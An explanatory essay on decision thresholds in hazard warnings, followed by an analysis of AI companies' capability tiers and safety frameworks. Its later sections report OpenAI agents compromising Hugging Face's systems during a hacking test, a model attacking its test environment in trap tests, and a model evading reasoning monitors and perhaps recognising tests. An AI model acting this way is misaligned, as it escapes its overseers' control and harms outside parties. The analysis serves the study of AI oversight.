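If a grower should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost passes 3%, a lamp that lights up at that point is as useful as the full forecast. The 3% threshold assumes that only the average cost over many nights matters. A grower whom one bad frost would bankrupt should light the heaters at a lower chance of frost.

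Other people have different thresholds. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists several estimates of the cost of protection divided by the loss:

| Decision | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 1% to 12% |
| Protecting orchards | 2% to 5% |
| Protecting raisins as they dry | 3% |
| Gritting winter roads | 12.5% |

On a night with an 8% chance of frost, the grower should light the heaters and the road crew should stay at home. If forecasters set the lamp to come on at 3%, the crew will often go out when it isn't worth it. If they set it to come on at 12.5%, it will stay off on 8% nights, and the grower will lose an average of £2,000 each time.

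Richardson tested this with five-day forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. For users whose cost was about 0.3 of the loss, a yes-or-no forecast provided up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect one. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit, and every ratio in the table is below 0.2. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could choose their own threshold.

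### A hospital's reserve beds

One number may also not be enough for a single user who has to decide how much to prepare. Hazards A and B both have an expected loss of 1, but A affects 2 people and B affects 1,000. Suppose a hospital faces one of them, and the injured victims would need beds. If the hospital planned by expected loss, it would reserve one bed, which is too few for either hazard.

The hospital can treat each extra bed as a separate decision. If going without a needed bed is 100 times as bad as paying for a reserve bed for a year, a bed is worth keeping when the chance of needing it is above 1%.

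| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of needing the beds | 50% | 0.1% |
| Beds needed if it strikes | 2 | 1,000 |
| Beds worth keeping if a shortage is 100 times as bad | 2 | 0 |
| Beds worth keeping if a shortage is 2,000 times as bad | 2 | 1,000 |

The hospital needs the probability and the size of the loss separately.

### One audience and one list of actions

A public scale works best when everyone who uses it has the same list of actions in the same order. Japan has tried to build such a scale. It introduced five alert levels in 2019, after deadly floods the year before, but residents struggled to connect them with weather warnings, whose names varied by hazard. According to News On Japan's *Japan Revamps Disaster Alert System*, a revision that took effect on 29 May 2026 added the level number to every warning for river floods, heavy rain, landslides and storm surges.

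*Five-Level System Simplifies Disaster Information Sharing in Japan* (2026) lists actions by alert level. At level 2, households check their evacuation routes. Older people and others who need help leave at level 3, and everyone else in danger leaves at level 4. The two groups can share a scale because they take the same action at different times.

At level 5 the advice changes from leaving to sheltering in place, because the disaster has begun or is about to and leaving may be more dangerous than staying. Someone who assumed that a higher level always means a stronger reason to leave would set out at the worst time. Xinhua's *Level 5 heavy rain warnings issued for areas in central Japan* (2026) reported that drivers had abandoned about 2,500 vehicles during floods in Chiba that August. The scale is still defensible because Japan publishes the action to take at each level and tells people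 not to wait for level 5.

Forecasters may also have different interests from the people they warn. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, invented penalty points for each group. A resident loses 25 points by acting on a red warning, whatever the weather, and 100 if the heaviest rain arrives with no warning. A forecaster loses 70 points for issuing a red warning before a nearly dry day, because false alarms are embarrassing.

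Suppose there is a 40% chance of the heaviest category of rain and a 20% chance of each of the three lighter ones. These are the expected penalties:

| Warning | Resident | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 72 | 56 |
| Yellow | 38 | 34 |
| Amber | 28 | 16 |
| Red | 25 | 26 |

A red warning is best for the resident and an amber one for the forecaster. When the researchers applied the penalties to rain forecasts for Devon, the resident's best warning was higher than the forecaster's in six of the eight forecast categories and the same in the other two. They warn that forecasters may adjust their warnings to protect themselves unless the users' losses are explicit.

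Real forecasters and users may disagree less. PreventionWeb's *Investigating the decision thresholds for impact-based warnings in South East Asia* compared the two groups in the Philippines and found no evidence that they used different thresholds. For users who do differ, Economou and colleagues suggest letting people enter their own losses once and then receive personal warnings by text message, so each person gets a single level that fits their decision.

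### Boundaries where the best action changes

A boundary between two levels is useful if people should act differently on either side of it. Canadian provinces set fire danger classes by how often each occurs, so "extreme" might mean the worst 3% of days in the season. The class shows that a day is unusual, but not whether fire crews need different tactics.

Australian researchers looked for changes in tactics when they designed a new fire danger system. In *A framework for defining fire danger to support fire management operations*, Hollis, Matthews and colleagues (2024) describe reviewing training manuals, re-examining house losses from 337 past fire runs and consulting fire managers. They set the lowest boundary where a fire starts to sustain itself, which they put at 100 kilowatts per metre of fire front in forest but 50 in grassland, so the same level can correspond to different physical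 measurements.

They also asked managers how a score of 60 on the old forest index, rated "severe", differed in practice from a score of 100 or more, rated "catastrophic". The managers described more public warnings, fire bans and park closures at the higher score, but no difference in how fires behaved or in the options for fighting them. So the boundary was useful to officials who close parks, but not to crews choosing how to attack a fire.

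The system that Australia adopted in September 2022 therefore has two scales. The public sees four ratings, each with an action, from "plan and prepare" at moderate to leaving bushfire risk areas at catastrophic, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Fire weather services*. AFAC's *AFDRS design* explains that fire managers also get a Fire Behaviour Index, which starts at 0 and can exceed 100, to support finer decisions. The Australian Fire Danger Rating System's *Fire Behaviour Index* (2023) divides the index at 6, 12, 24, 50 and 100.

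### Magnitude and intensity

A level can safely leave out a quantity that stays constant or rises and falls with the one it measures. The 2009 pandemic phases did not meet this condition because H1N1 spread widely but was less severe than planners had expected. Australia's framework may also fall short, though by less, because it describes how a fire would behave once it started but not how likely one is to start. That likelihood varies with lightning and human activity, so a manager deciding how many crews to have on duty needs to know it as well.

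Earthquake scientists avoid the problem by using two numbers, magnitude for the source and intensity for the shaking at each place. American scientists measure intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale of 1931, which is based on effects such as people waking, furniture moving and chimneys breaking. According to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, intensity depends mostly on the distance from the rupture, but also on the rupture's direction and the ground beneath.

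An earthquake's magnitude and its intensity near the epicentre usually rise together. An archived table, *Magnitude / Intensity Comparison*, lists typical maximum intensities of IV or V for magnitudes in the fours, VII to IX for those in the sixes, and VIII or higher for magnitudes of 7 and above.

Someone who lives near the epicentre could therefore estimate how strong the shaking was from the magnitude alone. Elsewhere, magnitude is not a reliable guide to shaking. USGS points out that an earthquake that kills many people in a city can have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife. A rescue coordinator choosing where to send teams needs to know the intensity in each area.

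A tsunami forecaster needs the magnitude, because people may not feel even a large earthquake under the ocean. The lack of time also justifies relying on this one number at first. Not every large undersea earthquake causes a dangerous wave, but a coastal town may have only minutes to evacuate and can't wait for better measurements. Once those measurements arrive, the magnitude alone is no longer enough, and the forecaster should update the warning.

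If there is time and the missing quantities matter, an agency can publish them beside the level, as the Met Office does with its ticked cell. This helps only people who see the extra information and can use it. Australia's system therefore gives the detailed index to fire managers and a recommended action to everyone else.

### The case for a single level

The best argument for a single level is that people in danger have little time to think. In August 2026 Japan's weather agency issued a level 5 warning at 6:20 a.m., after more than 200 mm of rain had fallen in six hours. Few people woken by that warning could have made good use of separate figures for likelihood, spread and severity.

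A shared level also lets different organisations act together without a meeting. At the higher Australian fire ratings, officials restrict industries, close parks and move fire crews, and they can plan these steps in advance. A level is easy to remember too. A forecaster explaining the Japanese changes told viewers that the most important thing was that level 4 means leaving dangerous areas.

Finally, a level agreed in advance is hard to argue with in a crisis. A mayor who wants to evacuate a seaside town on a holiday weekend will hear many reasons to wait, some from people who would lose money. If the town decided in the winter that everyone leaves at level 4, the mayor only has to establish whether the level is 4. This protects the mayor from pressure, but makes a badly chosen threshold harder to override. Japanese officials tell residents not to wait for a formal order if conditions around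 them are already dangerous.

These arguments are much weaker for a hazard that develops over months. They also assume that people know what to do at each level. Before Australia changed its fire ratings, people remembered seeing the roadside signs but could not recall acting on them, according to IAWF's *The future of forecasting fire danger*. The designers responded with fewer levels, plainer words and an action for each level.

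### False alarms

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms. In their data from 1986 to 2004, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But areas can differ in other ways that affect deaths, and later surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states suggested that worries about false alarms making people complacent were exaggerated.

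An experiment gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reported that false alarms had a moderate effect among the 354 participants. People were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability.

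Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, give equations for how distrust changes the best threshold for a warning. They assume for simplicity that every forecast probability is equally common. If the share of people who obey is fixed, the best threshold is still the cost of protection divided by the loss. Suppose instead that each percentage point of false alarms loses one percentage point of compliance, and that protection costs a tenth of the loss:

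| Warn when the probability is above | False alarms | People who obey | Average cost, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 55% | 0.28 |
| 37% | 32% | 68% | 0.25 |

Raising the warning threshold to 37% gives the lowest average cost. But someone who always obeys warnings would be better off with a threshold of 10%, and now gets no warning when the chance is between 10% and 37%. Publishing the probability as well would let that person act anyway.

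American tornado forecasters have moved in this direction. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, their skill hadn't changed in recent years, but they were using a higher threshold for warnings, which meant fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change, but it also shows how an agency can improve its false-alarm record without forecasting any better.

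### What a single level costs

Different situations can look the same when they share a level, as Fukushima and Chernobyl did at level 7. Hollis and colleagues cite an argument that, under catastrophic conditions, a grassland fire is unlikely to threaten as many lives and homes as a forest fire. If both areas have the same rating, residents may reasonably assume that the danger is the same. The shared rating does little harm if everyone should leave both areas, but it could mislead an official who has enough buses to evacuate only one.

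Sharp boundaries also give people a reason to adjust the measurements. If a level closes a business or triggers a payment, everyone involved knows which small change would prevent or cause it. The pressure to adjust is greatest when the evidence is least certain, because that is when officials can most easily defend either level. Publishing the measurements makes adjustments easier to detect.

Changing a level can reduce trust even when the change is correct. People may see a higher level as proof that officials hid the danger, or a lower one as proof that they exaggerated it. Vague rules cause needless changes. Taggart and Wilke warn that two forecasters with the same view of a storm can issue different levels, so the public message may fluctuate and the service may lose credibility. An agency can limit the damage by publishing its rules beforehand and explaining each change, including whether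 the hazard or only the evidence has changed.

### Questions for any scale

A single level is defensible if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Do the people who use it share one list of actions, in the same order?
- Does the best action change at each boundary between levels?

If the level leaves out something that could change a decision, the answer to at least one of these should also be yes:

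- Does the missing quantity stay constant, or rise and fall with the one the level measures?
- Do people have to act before anyone can measure it?
- Can the people who need it find it beside the level?

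## What AI capability tiers measure

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that set out what they will do when a model becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. Most of these frameworks sort models into capability tiers based on what a model can do, and a higher tier usually means the company must take more precautions. The main users of the tiers are the company's own staff, regulators and outside researchers.

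How much harm a model does depends on its capability and also on access (who can use it and which tools it can reach), safeguards (such as refusals, monitoring and security) and propensity (how often it does a harmful thing it is able to do). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include testing models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities, but METR stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk.

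### OpenAI's four risk levels in 2023

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model got two ratings per category. The pre-mitigation rating measured inherent risk, the risk a model would pose with no safeguards, and the post-mitigation rating measured residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

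A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, as under the worst-criterion rule. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated Medium or below after mitigation, and would continue developing it only if it rated High or below.

The ratings before and after mitigation used the same four words, so "Medium" after mitigation could describe a weak model or a dangerous one with good filters. OpenAI got the second rating by rerunning its capability tests with the model's safeguards on. It later called this approach flawed. One likely reason is that such a test mostly shows whether a model refuses the test questions, while a determined attacker would try to get round the refusals. Test scores also don't reflect measures such as banning suspicious users.

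### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates a model's capability level from the safeguards around it. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. That change fits the test that the best action should differ on either side of each boundary in a scale.

A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The thresholds, slightly shortened, are:

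| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
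| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI considered likelihood and severity when it chose these thresholds. For example, it set the biological High threshold where it expected terrorist attacks with known agents to become significantly more likely. But when it rates a particular model, it assesses whether the model can do what the threshold describes, and doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is.

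To measure a model's capability, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. Access has a small effect on the testing, since OpenAI says it should test a model more aggressively if it plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to modify. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results with any other evidence, so a test score alone doesn't decide the level.

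Staff assess safeguards in the next step, in a separate Safeguards Report that covers the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains. The advisory group then says whether it thinks the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk, but OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

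Propensity also matters at this step. One permitted argument for release is that the model reliably follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception. A model that can run a cyberattack but never tries to is therefore still rated High, and its good behaviour counts only towards the case for releasing it.

OpenAI sets no number for how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review, praised the new structure but complained that the safeguards sections mostly leave out the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. This means the same capability level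 can come with different safeguards in different years.

The safeguards differ between categories too. At High, a model in the self-improvement category needs only security controls, such as protection against theft, while one in the biological category also needs safeguards against misuse before its release.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that its harms don't fit the definition of severe harm and mostly need society-wide solutions. In the 2023 version, a model reached Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The blogger thezvi quoted that threshold in the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found the argument for removal "entirely unpersuasive".

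### Cyber capability and long-range autonomy

A model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems OpenAI uses to confine and monitor it. OpenAI's third requirement for High cyber capability is therefore safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Critics and OpenAI disagree about when the requirement applies.

The dispute comes from two neighbouring columns in the framework's table. In the risk column, OpenAI describes a model getting round its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use but doesn't mention autonomy.

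In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the misalignment safeguards that its cyber rating required. OpenAI replied that its wording of the requirement was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models with both that cyber rating and long-range autonomy, and that it did not believe this model had long-range autonomy.

The two readings differ only for a model with High cyber capability and no long-range autonomy. The critics' reading is closer to the text, because the column that lists the requirements does not make long-range autonomy a condition. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the requirements to some extent, because a model that loses track of a task after an hour is much less likely to escape and stay hidden.

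The choice of reading mainly affects what OpenAI has to prove. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could still argue that the model lacks autonomy, which the framework lists as an acceptable argument in a case against misalignment risk. But it would have to support that argument with autonomy tests and submit it to the advisory group. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement to make such a case doesn't apply.

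Long-range autonomy is also a poor condition to rely on, because the framework gives no High or Critical threshold for it. OpenAI put it among its "Research Categories", whose threats it doesn't yet understand well enough to track formally. A rule that requires two conditions, like the famine rule that requires three, can fail when one of them is hard to measure. Cybersecurity is the only category whose High level calls for misalignment safeguards, so the narrow reading requires them in few cases.

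### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough at that level. Until it did, its rule was to halt further development of any model that reached it.

On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promised only to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, and gave no date. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, and still linked to the 2025 framework.

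OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite by late November 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it offered early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a training run, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Both documents are about precautions, and neither appears to replace the High and Critical thresholds.

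According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, later proposed a series of capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. All developers would share the thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one.

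Perplexity is quick to measure and hard to dispute, but it is a weak indicator of any particular harm, since two models with the same perplexity could differ a lot in biology or hacking. If developers adopted it as a scale of general ability, they would still need something like the present categories to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It named its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after biosafety levels, which describe the precautions in a laboratory, such as sealed rooms and protective suits. People also speak loosely of a "level 4 virus", and they have likewise come to apply Anthropic's levels to the models themselves.

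The first version of the policy used each level both for a kind of model and for the precautions it needed. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 covered those that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. In October 2024, version 2 separated the two by defining Capability Thresholds for models. When a model reached certain thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 Security Standard or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

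Strictly, "ASL" now referred to a set of safeguards. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four layers planned for ASL-3 deployment: access controls, automatic real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to new ways of getting around the other three. Yet people still called Claude models "ASL-2" or "ASL-3", as if the number were a grade for the model.

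When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. The label "ASL-3 model" was therefore misleading, since it could mean that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold or that Anthropic couldn't yet rule this out.

The safeguards behind the label could also change while the label stayed the same. Eight days before that release, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers the standard had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

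### Risk reports and the newer thresholds

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold concerned a model's ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

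Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made reports of this kind central to the policy. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, and roadmaps of its safety goals. It also separates the safeguards it plans to use regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

A Risk Report can take into account likelihood, severity, safeguards and propensity. It also covers everything the company has released, whereas a capability level applies to one model. This makes the report more informative than a level, because several models that are each below a threshold can still add to the same danger. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can more easily see that a company broke a rule tied to a threshold than that it underestimated a risk.

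Anthropic kept capability thresholds in the new policy, including two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons and CB-2 concerns help with new ones, so they roughly match OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology.

Later versions have changed the details of these thresholds and of who checks the reports:

- **Version 3.1 (April 2026)** clarified a threshold for AI research, which a model reaches when it helps to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.
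- **Version 3.2 (April 2026)** let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (May 2026)** revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger Anthropic had in mind more closely.

Because of the last change, a finding in April 2026 that a model was below the threshold for new weapons may not mean the same thing as one in June.

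### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind has used Critical Capability Levels since it published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. To set a level, it works out how a model could cause severe harm in a field such as biology or hacking, then identifies the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to that harm. A model at that level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, so the level describes inherent risk.

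In the September 2025 version, some definitions refer to expected harm. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is close to expected loss, so the definition includes both likelihood and severity. A test of what the model knows can't measure expected harm directly, because evaluators also have to assume how many people would attempt an attack and how often the model's help would make the difference.

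In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, presumably so it could respond to models before they reached a critical level. Its tests already left a similar margin by using alert thresholds that a model should cross before the critical level.

Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches a critical level. The company first assesses the inherent risk, then adds safeguards and tests how well they work. It presents the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which takes account of how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. A governance body inside the company must accept the safety case before general release. Good safeguards can win that acceptance, but they don't lower the model's capability level, whereas under OpenAI's 2023 system they could have lowered a High rating to Medium.

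### The risk tiers in the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They normally define their own tiers for each risk.

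Developers must base the tiers on capabilities and make them measurable, and may add propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. This avoids a problem with the nuclear scale, whose highest level, 7, could not separate Chernobyl from Fukushima. Developers then estimate the probability and severity of harm, take their safeguards into account, and decide with a margin of safety whether the risk is acceptable.

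Each developer writes its own tiers, so one company's second tier needn't match another's. A single company can also have two systems. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, and said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. The new document has tiers for harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. A very persuasive model could therefore reach a tier in the new document but have no level in the older one.

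### Where each quantity enters

In the table, "threshold" means that the designers considered a quantity when they defined the level, but nobody has to measure it separately to rate a model. "Later step" means that the quantity counts only when the company chooses safeguards or decides whether to release the model.

| Framework | Capability | Access | Propensity | Safeguards | Likelihood | Severity |
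|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Level | Partly, as a mitigation | Mostly left out | Level after mitigation | Threshold | Threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Level | Later step, and choice of tests | Later step | Later step | Threshold and later step | Threshold and later step |
| Anthropic, version 2 (ASLs) | Triggers the level | Level, as a safeguard | Later step, for some thresholds | Level | Threshold | Threshold |
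| Anthropic, version 3 | Level | Later step | Later step | Later step | Threshold and later step | Threshold and later step |
| Google DeepMind | Level | Later step | Left out of the level | Later step | Threshold and later step | Threshold and later step |
| EU code | Level | Later step | Optional in the level | Later step | Optional in the level, and later step | Optional in the level, and later step |

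Capability is the only quantity that sets or triggers the level in every row. The levels still aren't comparable across companies, because a higher level at OpenAI or Google DeepMind means a more dangerous model, while a higher ASL means stronger protection, which a company could in principle give to a harmless model.

Confidence has no column because none of these systems includes it in the level. When in doubt, the companies mostly round up, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its Astra model. It also paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Rounding up is a sensible way to choose precautions, but it means the level doesn't show whether a company has strong evidence that a model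 has Critical capabilities or too little evidence to rule them out.

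## Do AI capability tiers confuse capability with risk?

A capability tier could describe what a model can do or how much harm to expect from it, and these can be very different. A model that can break into well-defended networks is a serious danger if anyone can use it, but a much smaller one if it runs on an isolated computer that only ten engineers can reach, even though its capability is the same.

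Most AI developers define their tiers by capability and consider harm when they choose the thresholds. The complaint that tiers confuse capability with risk can therefore mean that either the companies or outsiders treat a rating as a finding about risk. There is better evidence that outsiders do.

### Critical capability and "critical" risk

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability, and said it believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for a release. These statements are compatible only if Critical describes what Astra can do. If it described risk, OpenAI would have been calling the risk critical and acceptably low at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) nevertheless reported on the same day that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's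 framework.

OpenAI's own terms have contributed to the confusion between capability and risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what models could do and not by the likelihood and severity of harm. The current framework uses "capability", but the level name "Critical" still sounds like an emergency. People similarly read FIRST's software vulnerability scores as measures of risk, despite its warnings.

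News reports can also leave out how certain a rating is. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Three days later Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities" in testing. OpenAI reached that conclusion in September, but in August it was still gathering evidence.

### The same tier with different access

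Models at the same tier can pose different risks, because companies release them to different people and with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models of different strength, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each one.

OpenAI also offers Sol, the strongest of the three, in more than one form. The standard version has system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. According to Axios, security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue can use Sol without those safeguards, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built that model from Sol and trained it to refuse fewer of the risky requests that both defenders and attackers make.

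In November, CNA reported that OpenAI had rated a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers.

| Model | Cybersecurity tier | Who can use it | Restrictions on cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | High | General customers | System-level screening |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | High | Security defenders | No system-level cyber guardrails |
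| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | Daybreak Red customers | Trained to refuse less |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Critical | General customers | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Vetted Daybreak Red customers | Built for finding and exploiting flaws |

The table doesn't show which Critical model poses the greater risk. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to misuse Astra and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get help. If vetting lets two criminals reach GPT-6 Cyber and nothing stops them afterwards, only two get help, but that help may be more useful. Ranking the two models by residual risk would require estimates of all these numbers, but rating their capability doesn't.

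### Containment and propensity

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The same models, with the same capability, could therefore have been harmless or harmful depending on their containment.

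Risk also depends on the setting. Evaluators test models with weakened refusals and good tools, so the tests that determine a tier can be dangerous. If companies assigned a rating only at the end of testing, it would come too late to protect against this. OpenAI responded to the incident and to the early evidence about Astra by strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

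Propensity can even fall as capability rises. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation involved in the incident, and added traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, triggered the traps in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is one tier higher, never did.

This is the developer's own evidence about a few test situations. OpenAI later added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The evidence on Astra's risk is therefore mixed, and the label "Critical"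 does not reflect any of it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology offers the clearest test of how well capability scores translate into practical help. By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written questions. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher writing for METR (2026). As a precaution, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in June OpenAI set out stronger protections as its models approached the High capability tier in biology.

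*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from that summer that tested whether AI helped people do practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters off.

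Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of each task. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

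So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the researchers would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

Other limits make it hard to apply the result to real misuse. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which would make real attempts harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and more skilled users might have got more out of the models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

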